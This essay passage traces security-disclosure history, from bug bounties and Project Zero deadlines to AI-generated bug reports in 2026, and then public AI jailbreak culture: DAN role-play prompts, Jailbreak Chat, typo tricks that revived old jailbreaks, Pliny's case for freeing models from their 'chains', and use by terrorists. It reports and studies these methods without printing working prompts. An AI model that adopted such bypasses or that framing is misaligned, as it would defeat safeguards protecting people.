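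A later and more direct study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a limited way. It reports that full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more targets. According to a Temple University summary, the total number of attacks did not change, but they came earlier in a flaw's life and ended sooner. This evidence supports both Culp's claim that details help attackers to start and Schneier's claim that they shorten the window of exposure. Which effect matters more depends on how many people install the patch in the first days.

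None of these studies measured damage. A honeypot records an attempt whether or not it would have worked on a real machine, and it attracts many more random attacks than careful, targeted ones. The 2006 attack study also counted a vendor's short notice and a Bugtraq post with working code as the same kind of publication, although people had been arguing about that very difference. The data come mostly from a time when users installed patches by hand, so the effects may well be smaller or briefer now.

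The researchers also could not compare the world with one in which full disclosure had never existed. Vendors that patched a private report quickly in 2003 knew that the finder could go to Bugtraq, so the figures for private reports include some of the benefit of publication. The engineer Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that removing flaws one at a time did not noticeably improve software, and so did not justify the drawbacks of disclosing them. His argument depends largely on whether attackers would have found the same flaws on their own, because repairing a flaw that no attacker would have found protects nobody. The honeypot data could not settle this, because all 328 flaws came from a public database. Even the "secret" ones were later disclosed, and any flaws that attackers used without ever being caught are missing.

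## Bug bounties, deadlines and legal protection for security researchers

People who posted flaws on Bugtraq in the 1990s could win a reputation and sometimes force vendors to fix the flaws, but nobody paid them and some risked prosecution. Over the next two decades, vendors began to pay for private reports, and governments became more tolerant of good-faith testing. A team at Google kept up the pressure on vendors by publishing flaws on a fixed deadline. These arrangements suited a time when finding a serious flaw took skill and patience, but by 2026 AI tools had made it much easier.

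### How vendors started paying

In September 1995 Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, graduate students at Berkeley, showed that Netscape's web browser chose its secret keys so predictably that an eavesdropper could guess them. On 10 October Netscape offered rewards for bugs in the test version of its next browser, according to *Bugs Bounty* (1995), a copy of the company's press release. It offered $1,000 for a severe security flaw and Netscape merchandise for lesser bugs, according to the Associated Press' *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*. The timing suggests that the company wanted to repair its image as well as its software. Few other vendors offered similar rewards for years afterward.

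The next buyers were middlemen. From August 2002, the security company iDefense bought flaws for a few hundred dollars each, warned its own subscribers and told the vendor, which paid nothing. In 2005 TippingPoint, which made equipment that blocks network attacks, set up a similar program called the Zero Day Initiative, named after flaws that the vendor has had no time to fix. TippingPoint's customers got a filter that blocked attacks on a flaw before a patch existed. Finders could now earn money without dealing with a hostile vendor, but only people who paid got the early protection. Schneier had already raised the same objection about CERT/CC's paying subscribers.

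Mozilla (2004), the foundation behind the Firefox browser, announced a $500 reward for each critical flaw reported, with money from the software company Linspire and the entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth. Most large vendors still paid nothing. At a conference in March 2009, the well-known researchers Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov launched a protest under the slogan "No More Free Bugs". They argued that vendors were getting valuable work for free, often from people they might sue. Miller had just won $5,000 in a hacking contest by exploiting a flaw in Apple's browser that he had kept to himself since the year before.

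Google began paying for flaws in Chrome in January 2010, at $500 to $1,337 each, and extended the offer to its websites that November. The extension was legally bolder because it invited strangers to attack computers that Google was running. Microsoft waited until June 2013, when it offered up to $100,000 for new ways around Windows' built-in protections and up to $11,000 for flaws in the test version of Internet Explorer 11. Katie Moussouris, who designed the programme, had noticed that people who found flaws held them back until a product's final release, because middlemen did not buy flaws in test versions. Microsoft could therefore buy them early with little competition.

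The US Defense Department followed with Hack the Pentagon, which ran on five public websites from 18 April to 12 May 2016. About 1,400 people registered, more than 250 sent at least one report, and the department accepted 138 reports as valid and new. The pilot cost $150,000, about half of which went to the people who found the flaws. Ash Carter, the defense secretary, said that hiring a company to do the same work would have cost more than $1 million. Nobody tested that estimate, and part of the saving came from more than a thousand people who registered and earned nothing.

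### What the rewards buy

Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner compared three years of Google's and Mozilla's browser bounties in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013). Google spent about $580,000 on 501 rewards, and Mozilla about $570,000 on 190. The rewarded reports accounted for 28% of the fixed flaws listed in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Each programme cost around $190,000 a year, not much more than one skilled employee with overheads, and one employee would be unlikely to have found as many flaws.

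Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 at the time. Google usually paid $500 or $1,000, but far more for exceptional finds, and got over two and a half times as many flaws for the same money. The chance of a large prize may have attracted more people, although other differences between the two browsers could explain some of the gap. The arrangement was less attractive for finders, who generally could not make a full-time living from a single programme. The totals cover only the rewards, not the staff time spent on worthless reports.

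*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017), by Thomas Maillart and colleagues, examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations. The chance of a new discovery fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so after ten months a programme would produce discoveries at about 40% of its one-month rate. Average rewards rose as the easy flaws ran out, but finders still left for newer programmes. Each could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in one product before it made sense to look elsewhere. A newcomer with different skills might still find more, so a fall in reports is weak evidence that a product has become secure.

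Raising rewards does not help much either. Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng, also using HackerOne data, estimated in *Hacking for Good* (2021) that the supply of valid reports had a price elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2. On that estimate, doubling the rewards would bring in only 7% to 15% more reports. Curiosity and reputation evidently still motivated researchers, as they had motivated the phreaks and crackers. But HackerOne's data excludes people who sold flaws elsewhere, and those are the people higher rewards might have attracted.

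Buyers other than the software's maker could pay very well, and not only for iPhone exploits. Miller wrote in 2007 that he had sold a flaw in Linux software to a US government buyer for $50,000. In March 2012 the French company Vupen broke into Chrome at a contest and kept part of its method secret. Google was offering $60,000 for a complete Chrome exploit at its own contest, but Chaouki Bekrar, Vupen's chief executive, who later ran Zerodium, told Forbes, "We wouldn't share this with Google for even $1 million."

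A vendor that buys a flaw needs a description clear enough to repair it, while a spy agency needs a program that works reliably on other people's machines. Spy agencies often pay in instalments that stop when a patch appears, so the seller bears the risk of a repair. Miller lost a second sale because Microsoft repaired the flaw while he was still negotiating. Moussouris has argued that vendors should not try to match what spy agencies pay, because their own engineers would then earn more by leaving to find flaws than by staying to prevent them. Vendors can offer a quick, legal sale and public credit. That is enough for most flaws, since spies have little use for a bug in a shop's website, but it is much less likely to be enough for a reliable way into a stranger's phone or browser.

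### Project Zero's 90 days

In July 2014 Google announced Project Zero, a team of salaried researchers who look for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Vendors have little leverage over the researchers, since they want no reward and sign no agreement. The team gave each vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, then published the details automatically, whether or not a patch existed. The same rule applied to Google's own products. The team's reasons were similar to Schneier's in 2001, and a fixed period also meant it didn't have to negotiate each case.

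In January 2015, Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before the patch was due, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Chris Betz, a senior security manager at Microsoft, objected that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". The next month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that had already scheduled a patch. It also reported that vendors had fixed 85% of the flaws the team found within the 90-day deadline, and 95% of the more recent ones.

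Repairs later became even faster, averaging 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Vendors could evidently work faster when someone was going to publish. But part of the improvement may have come from vendors handling Project Zero's reports before those of other researchers, who would then have waited longer.

The maintainers of a component may release a fix months before the phone or laptop makers that use the component pass it on. In July 2025 Project Zero therefore began a trial in which it announced the vendor, the product, the report date and the disclosure deadline within a week of reporting a flaw. It gave no technical details. Companies that used the affected product would know to ask about a coming patch, while attackers would learn little beyond which product to examine.

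### Prosecutors step back

A bounty gives permission only to test the systems of the organisation that offers it. Anyone who tested other American systems still risked liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which does not define "without authorization". Some courts had read the law broadly enough to make breaking a website's terms of use a federal crime.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* on 3 June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use for police work. The court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that liability depends on whether the "gates" to the information are up or down, meaning whether the person is allowed to access it at all, whatever the motive.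 The ruling made it much harder to prosecute a researcher merely for ignoring a website's terms, but the court left open whether a contract can limit access or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can do so. A researcher who gets past a login page to prove that it is weak still lacks authorisation, however good the reason.

The Justice Department dealt with part of that problem on 19 May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy takes its definition from the copyright exemption for such research. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must try to avoid harm, and must use the findings mainly to make people safer. Looking for flaws to extort money does not count. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw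 it.

European countries have protected researchers through separate national laws. Since February 2023, Belgian law has allowed people to test an organisation's systems without asking first. To be protected, they must have no fraudulent intent, do no more than necessary and report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They also may not publish without the centre's consent. In December 2025, Portugal created an exemption for researchers who report a flaw at once, seek no profit beyond their normal pay and, soon after the flaw is fixed, delete any data they obtained.

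Researchers in Germany had less legal protection. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 after he used a password he had found unencrypted in a company's software to open a database with records of about 700,000 shoppers. The justice ministry drafted an exemption for researchers that November, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass it. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 puts duties on vendors instead. From September 2026, it requires them to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products.

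### Payment in return for silence

By the time prosecutors were becoming less willing to charge researchers, contracts had become a more common reason for finders to keep quiet than fear of prosecution. A few platforms, mainly HackerOne and Bugcrowd, came to handle most bounties for client organisations. In 2018, about four-fifths of HackerOne's programmes were private, so only invited finders could take part, and they had to keep what they learned confidential.

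The legal scholar Amit Elazari examined the terms of many programmes and found that they often failed to authorise the testing they invited. Some required finders to obey terms of use that prohibited that testing. The company alone wrote the contract, so a finder who wanted money or legal protection had to accept any conditions it set, including silence. Elazari proposed standard safe harbour wording, in which a company promises not to sue or report people who test in good faith. Companies including Dropbox adopted similar language.

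Moussouris, a former chief policy officer at HackerOne, made a harsher criticism. In a 2020 investigation by the trade magazine CSO, she was among those who called the platforms' business a perversion of disclosure because it sold companies the finders' silence. In *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens drew on interviews with finders and criticised the platforms for relying on gig workers with little job security.

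The platforms replied that the client decides what to publish, and that a private programme lets an organisation deal with its worst problems before opening the programme to everyone. HackerOne's guidelines favoured openness. A report would become public 30 days after the case closed if neither side objected, and a finder could publish after 180 days if the vendor would not give a timetable. But a client's own policy took precedence. A finder under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) therefore could not threaten to publish, which was how Bugtraq users and Project Zero had made vendors repair flaws. The client could pay the finder and close the case without repairing the flaw.

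Uber misused its bounty programme more seriously. In late 2016 two intruders copied data on 57 million of its riders and drivers and demanded money. Although they were extortionists rather than researchers, Uber paid them $100,000 through the programme and had them sign NDAs that falsely stated they had taken no data. It told the public about the breach a year later. In October 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

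### The flood of AI-assisted reports

Bug bounties have always attracted some worthless reports, since a bad report takes little effort to send and a good one might earn money. Chatbots then made it possible to write a convincing report in minutes without understanding the software. In 2025 many such reports went to curl, a free program for transferring data that has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to its lead developer, Stenberg (2026). LWN, a news site for Linux programmers, described his attempts to stop them. A form asking people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports.

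The project returned to HackerOne in March, without rewards, and by then the reports had changed. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Nearly all showed signs of AI use, but 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, as in the years before the flood. Many of the others pointed to ordinary bugs. Developers from more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

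Ending the payments may have deterred people looking for easy money, but it cannot explain why good reports increased. Better AI models are the likelier cause. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) says that the reports sent to open-source projects and companies generally improved markedly a few months into the year.

Good reports made more work for the maintainers than bad ones, because they had to repair the flaws. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quoted in *The pressure*. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July. The CVE Program's rules required a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours, and Stenberg told the organisation that curl would ignore these rules. No known emergency followed. Stenberg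 (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the October release would repair 22 flaws, including curl's first since 2023 with a severity of "high".

Report quality did not improve for everyone. Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were wrong or of little value, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software. It said "the vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were not valid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). People who handle reports gave mixed accounts at the CVE Program's July forum, for which more than 700 had registered. Some described ten times as many reports as before, duplicates, backlogs and burnout.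 Obviously bad reports were disappearing, but wrong reports now looked as professional as correct ones, so checking them took longer.

The number of publicly catalogued flaws has grown more slowly than the number of reports submitted. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported 18,247 new CVE records by mid-April, 27.9% more than in the same period of 2025. The researcher Jerry Gamblin forecast 70,135 for the whole year, up from 48,171 in 2025. The most serious flaws increased faster. Epoch AI (2026) counted high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 large organisations and found more than 3.5 times as many in June as in any month before April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws by itself. Epoch AI warned that part of the increase may reflect more people looking for flaws.

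Gamblin told the July forum that none of this was a catastrophe, because few of the flaws ever need urgent action. That is a fair point for a company deciding what to patch first, but it is less reassuring to volunteers who must read every report to find the few that matter.

Money has started to move from finding flaws to repairing them. In spring 2026 HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund for shared software that had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% of it for discoveries. HackerOne said AI was making discovery faster and broader, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, then announced in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that it could no longer pay finders either. Google reduced many Chrome rewards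 but kept its top offer of $250,000 for a complete exploit. It still expected to spend more in total than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025, according to SecurityWeek (2026).

Repair has fallen far behind discovery in Anthropic's own search for flaws. By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6%, according to Coopersmith's (2026) mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). The later total includes 3,225 reports sent to maintainers without an outside check, some of which will be false alarms. Outside security firms checked a sample of 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had nearly 38,000 candidates altogether and said that human review limited the number it could report.

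### Shorter embargoes

An embargo protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw. In 2017 the RAND Corporation studied about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders independently discovered 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%. Also in 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a yearly rate of 15% to 20%, using flaws that ordinary researchers had reported, mostly in browsers and Android. Even at that higher rate, most flaws would not be rediscovered during a 90-day embargo.

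AI makes it more likely that different people will find the same flaw, because many people run similar models on the same public code. Aniszczyk and colleagues describe a dozen people reporting one flaw to a project at about the same time. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, found several cases in which a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report of the flaw. In at least one of these cases, another company had found the flaw, which was in the encryption library OpenSSL, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

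In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, an open-source maintainer, wrote to a security mailing list that he was tempted to treat every flaw found with AI as easy for others to find, and to stop using embargoes. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, answered that the ease depends on how the flaw was found. Anyone could probably find a flaw that a small model finds on a desktop computer, but others may not be able to find one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. Dahlman added that dropping the embargo would not speed up repairs and would turn every report into an emergency.

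Project Zero accepted part of each argument. On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would keep a deadline but shorten it in stages. The team would also stop delaying publication of the details to give users extra time to install a patch. She argued that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the delay had mainly created a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero was also finding several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and no longer had time to negotiate over each one.

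| In force from | Time for a repair | When Project Zero publishes details |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 90 days | When the vendor releases a patch, or after 90 days |
| January 2020 | 90 days | After 90 days, even if the patch came earlier |
| 2021 | 90 days | 30 days after a patch that met the deadline, otherwise after 90 days |
| November 2026 | 90 days | After 90 days |
| February 2027 | 60 days | After 60 days |
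| January 2028 | 30 days | After 30 days |

Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users while companies were still improving their repair systems. They also feared that engineers would fix the flaws Project Zero reported before worse ones, and that some vendors would stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible. The gradual schedule does more to address the risks of exposing users and of vendors giving up than the risk of engineers fixing less serious flaws first.

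Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a faster change. From January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days to deal with serious flaws and 45 for the rest, instead of 90. Anthropic said it was seeing more rediscovery as models improved. Unlike Project Zero, it will still withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch and will set deadlines by severity. Silvanovich rejects severity-based deadlines because a flaw's severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic also admitted that some serious flaws had passed its 90-day limit without publication, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. A shorter limit will have little effect if the company keeps granting extensions, although strict enforcement would be hardest on volunteers who already have more reports than they can handle. Anthropic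 promised to include a proposed patch where it could, and to agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project.

Even when a bug is fixed quickly, the fix can take years to reach everyone. In 2026, staff at a large American power company found an old copy of curl's code on a Windows machine and asked Stenberg to update it. He couldn't, because another company's program had installed it in a form that only that company could safely replace. He advised them to find out which program was using it.

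## Public sharing of AI jailbreaks

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people who found software flaws could already use bounties, disclosure deadlines and a growing set of legal protections. The people who found the first ChatGPT jailbreaks used none of these. They posted their prompts on Reddit and Twitter, where anyone, including OpenAI's staff, could read and copy them. This was in effect full disclosure, although much of the early output was only silly or rude.

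### DAN

The best-known early jailbreak, DAN (short for "do anything now"), came from a 22-year-old electrical engineering student who gave reporters only the name Walker. In December 2022 he was reading r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum where users showed one another how to make the chatbot imitate a computer terminal or a spiteful teenager. Many were making "evil" versions. Walker told Business Insider that he wanted a neutral character that ignored the restrictions, some of which he thought blocked harmless material. He wrote a prompt asking ChatGPT to play DAN in about an hour.

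The post rose to the top of the forum, and other users copied the trick. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), ChatGPT's answers in the role of DAN attributed President Kennedy's assassination to the CIA and gave a date when AI would escape human control. Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked and suspected OpenAI of blocking it. The company declined to comment on DAN. Its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had said in December that it was updating the model every week, but OpenAI seldom explained how it dealt with a particular loophole.

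Users reworded the DAN prompt until it worked again and posted the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. In February 2023 a user called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which went viral. It added a game with an invented penalty for leaving the character.

OpenAI did not announce when it had fixed a jailbreak, so it was hard for users to know why a prompt had stopped working. When Apple patched an iPhone flaw, it released a numbered update, and the old jailbreak stopped working on every phone that installed the update. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a user whose prompt failed could not tell whether OpenAI had blocked it or whether it might work on another try.

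### Jailbreak Chat

Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, liked the jailbreak forums but found them disorganised. In early 2023 he built Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected his own prompts and others from Reddit and elsewhere. Visitors could add prompts, try other people's and vote on whether they worked. Voters could change their votes at any time, as *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) explains, so a prompt's score roughly indicated whether it still worked. Both attackers and OpenAI could therefore use the site's ranking to find the most reliable prompts.

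Albert compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game (Metz, 2023, *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*). In a podcast interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*, he argued that OpenAI's safety training made its models blander and less capable, and that jailbreaks were a way to push back. He accepted limits on plainly illegal things, such as making drugs, but wanted users to decide the rest.

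Most of the prompts on Albert's site were general-purpose, so a person who wanted medical advice and a person who wanted to make a weapon could paste in the same text. He told Metz that he had used jailbreaks to get directions for building weapons.

OpenAI's response was mixed. Its president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models. He added that OpenAI was considering a bounty. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to test the limits, but that it would warn, suspend or ban those who kept submitting prompts that broke its rules. OpenAI soon announced a bounty that excluded jailbreaks, and Albert wondered on the podcast whether the encouragement had been "lip service".

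In June 2023, Albert announced in *Anthropic's first prompt engineer* that he had joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, he now leads the team that helps outside developers use its Claude models. Jailbreak Chat had stopped adding prompts by June 2023, although *JailbreaksOverTime* describes the site as maintained until 2024, perhaps because people could still read it and vote. JailbreakMe's major releases had similarly ended around the time Apple hired Nicholas Allegra. In both cases other people continued the work, and in 2023 they filled the gap within a few months.

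### How prompts spread in 2023

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The prompts came from 14 sources, including three Reddit forums, three websites and six groups on Discord, a chat service where people join groups through invitation links.

The paper's 131 "jailbreak communities" are sets of prompts that a program grouped by similar wording, not groups of people. Each is roughly one prompt with its rewritten versions. Most were very small. On average, communities with fewer than nine prompts involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. The earliest copy of DAN in the collection dates from 8 January 2023, so the collection lacks Walker's original post and whatever else people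 shared on r/ChatGPT in those first weeks.

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Just 28 shared them over more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active, on Discord, posted 36 over about eight months and moved on to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models appeared. There may have been even fewer committed people, since one person can have accounts on several platforms. Software cracking also depended on a small core, but that core did most of the cracking, whereas occasional contributors wrote most of these jailbreaks.

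New prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. From September 2023, websites supplied more than three-quarters of new jailbreaks. FlowGPT accounted for all of these, since the other two websites had no new prompts in the data after June. The study did not follow Twitter, which was important to several of the best-known jailbreakers. People on FlowGPT began to offer a jailbreak and a model together, ready to use, so users did not need to know how to jailbreak, much as players of a cracked game did not need to know how to crack it.

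Some finders tried to keep their prompts from spreading. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found people in the comments asking one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The iPhone jailbreakers who held back a flaw in 2010 had reasoned the same way.

The researchers also measured how well the prompts worked. They combined five prompts from each of the 11 largest communities with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules prohibited, repeating each question five times. The table shows how often three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free ChatGPT, gave a real answer.

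| Version of GPT-3.5 | Without a jailbreak | Average for the jailbreaks | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The averages understate how much the jailbreaks increased answers to dangerous requests. GPT-3.5 already answered most questions about political lobbying and legal or financial matters, so jailbreaks could raise the rate only slightly there. For questions about illegal activity, they raised the March version's answer rate from 5% to 52%, and the most effective one got an answer every time.

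The changes that Reddit users noticed in early 2023 must have affected particular wordings, since the collection as a whole worked almost as well in June as in March. By November OpenAI had made a broader change. Many of the old prompts failed even with a harmless arithmetic question attached, which suggests that the company had started to detect the prompts themselves. But typing errors in a tenth of the words were enough to raise the best prompt's success rate from 48% to 86%. This supports Pliny the Prompter's later claim that changing a few words could make an old jailbreak work again, at least for the models of 2023.

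### Why people did it

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people by video in December 2022 and January 2023, when DAN was still new. They first approached those most active in public discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each one to suggest others. The group included security testers, professors, an artist and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm, and some worked for Microsoft or Google. Nearly all were men. The researchers had approached twelve people who were not, and four agreed to talk.

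Most of the jailbreakers did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One described falling into a "trance state" of trial and error for an hour or two. Many also worried about the technology. One wanted to show the public that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not have his models under control. Another wanted software builders to know that, without a fix for prompt injection, there were some products they should not build. Some were paid to test models or hoped to be, and many enjoyed the attention their posts received.

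The jailbreakers had no written rules, but they posted their methods openly, built on one another's ideas and were careful to give credit. One insisted that most of the examples in a popular blog post were other people's work. Only one remembered being criticised for publicising jailbreaks, and only once. Few kept orderly records, so much of what the group knew was scattered across screenshots and chat messages.

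Inie and colleagues call the activity non-malicious, but their method was very unlikely to find malice. They looked for people who shared jailbreaks openly, and they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to crimes. The study therefore provides good evidence about the early enthusiasts but little about the people who quietly copied their prompts.

A later survey of a broader group, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), found 228 people who had tried to jailbreak a chatbot, 168 of them men. Its percentages imply that this was about a quarter of the chatbot users in the sample, or about a third of the men and a sixth of the women. The jailbreakers' three main reasons were exploring the limits, entertainment and getting information that the chatbot had refused to give. Curiosity and fun still mattered two years later,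 with 98 or 99 men giving each as a reason, but 85 men wanted the information.

Phone phreaks had given similar reasons, and Abbie Hoffman's circle wanted to embarrass AT&T much as some jailbreakers wanted to embarrass OpenAI. But jailbreakers only had to write prompts, while phreaks needed equipment or a very good ear and crackers had to read machine code. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a study in which 92 people tried to write jailbreaks, found that participants without technical training could succeed, although those who rated their knowledge highly tended to do better.

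Jailbreakers wanted recognition, as crackers did, but crackers could keep their techniques secret. Sharing a working prompt reveals the technique, so jailbreakers had less to hide and more reason to care about credit. They also risked less than phreaks and crackers, some of whom went to prison. The penalty OpenAI described to Metz was the loss of an account.

### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny the Prompter, also known as Pliny the Liberator, became the most prominent person in this scene. Pliny told VentureBeat in May 2024 that they had started jailbreaking about nine months earlier, with no previous experience of breaking into anything. But the article dates Pliny's Discord group, BASI PROMPT1NG, to May 2023, so one of those dates must be slightly wrong. The group started with a few friends from Twitter who challenged one another to extract the hidden instructions from customised chatbots.

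Pliny specialised in jailbreaking models quickly. The GPT-4o jailbreak appeared four hours after the model's release, and by then Pliny had also jailbroken models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Cracking groups had also raced to be first to release a cracked copy of a new game, but they competed mainly with one another. Pliny described each success as a personal victory over the companies' researchers and resources.

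Pliny also made a broader argument for publishing, which was that jailbreaks would show people what the models could really do and made the models more useful, for instance for medical or financial analysis. Pliny further argued that removing a model's restrictions, which Pliny called "chains", might make a future conflict between people and sentient AI less likely. The phreaks and crackers had no similar reason, since none of them thought that telephone exchanges or games might deserve freedom.

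Pliny's arguments don't fit together very well. Pliny defended jailbreaking as the best chance of finding harmful flaws and patching them in time, but also said that none of Pliny's jailbreaks had ever been fully patched. If the flaws cannot be repaired, publishing them warns people not to rely on the safeguards but does not make the models safer. It also gives a working method to anyone who wants one. Pliny's view that content filters are futile was also too strong, since the strictest filters had made some models much harder to break.

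AI companies seem to have found Pliny annoying but useful. Pliny said that some had been in touch and were "quite impressed", and as of May 2024 companies had issued warnings but no bans. As far as Pliny knew, no government or private contractor had tried to buy jailbreaks, although phone exploits had sold for large sums for years.

By December 2025 Pliny was leading a smaller and more organised group called BT6. Latent Space's podcast *Jailbreaking AGI* described it as a collective of 28 hackers committed to "radical transparency". Pliny and a colleague called John V spoke on the podcast with their voices disguised. Pliny had also turned down a public challenge from Anthropic. The same-day releases continued, and in June 2026 Pliny announced a bypass of Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch.

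### The end of the Reddit forum

The largest public forum did not last as long. Reddit's r/ChatGPTJailbreak attracted 12,800 members in its first six months, according to Shen and colleagues. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that it had more than 229,000 in December 2025, when Reddit banned it without warning its members. Membership overstates activity, since many people join a forum to read or to copy something once, but the eighteenfold increase shows that interest had spread well beyond the enthusiasts whom Inie and colleagues interviewed.

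In its notice, Reddit cited a rule against interfering with normal use of the site. Some users guessed that the company wanted to protect its business with AI developers such as OpenAI, which buy access to its data, but nobody produced evidence of this. Members moved to Discord, and some put their prompts on decentralised platforms that no single company can shut down.

At about the same time, Pliny noticed that X (formerly Twitter) had changed its terms. From 15 January 2026, they banned jailbreaking and prompt injection aimed at overriding safety controls, and users who broke them could lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb added that GitHub, a code-sharing site where some jailbreakers kept collections of prompts, was removing such material. PiunikaWeb suspected that the platforms were coordinating, but offered only the timing as evidence.

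The new terms did not stop people from posting jailbreaks on X. The clause may have been meant mainly to protect Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that many jailbreakers still chose to publish there, partly, they thought, because developers' private programmes required finders to sign agreements that could silence them permanently. The main effect of Reddit's ban was probably to make jailbreaking harder for outsiders to see. Developers and researchers who could once read one large public forum now had to get into many private groups.

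### Criminal and terrorist use

Real crimes committed with jailbreaks have come to light since early 2024, when Willison wrote that none had. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains its members in jailbreaking. According to the report, members were using chatbots to troubleshoot weapons, design new explosive devices and plan attacks, and some former members expressed clear willingness to use chemical or biological weapons. Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks in their attacks. Shen and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that jailbreak prompts were appearing in underground services that sold access to misused models.

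These reports show that dangerous people now jailbreak AI models, and that at least one armed group thinks the skill is worth teaching. They don't show that those people relied on prompts from Reddit or X. The techniques have been public for years and are easy to learn, so they most likely copied them. But discovering a jailbreak takes little skill, and they could have done it without help, as thousands of hobbyists have.

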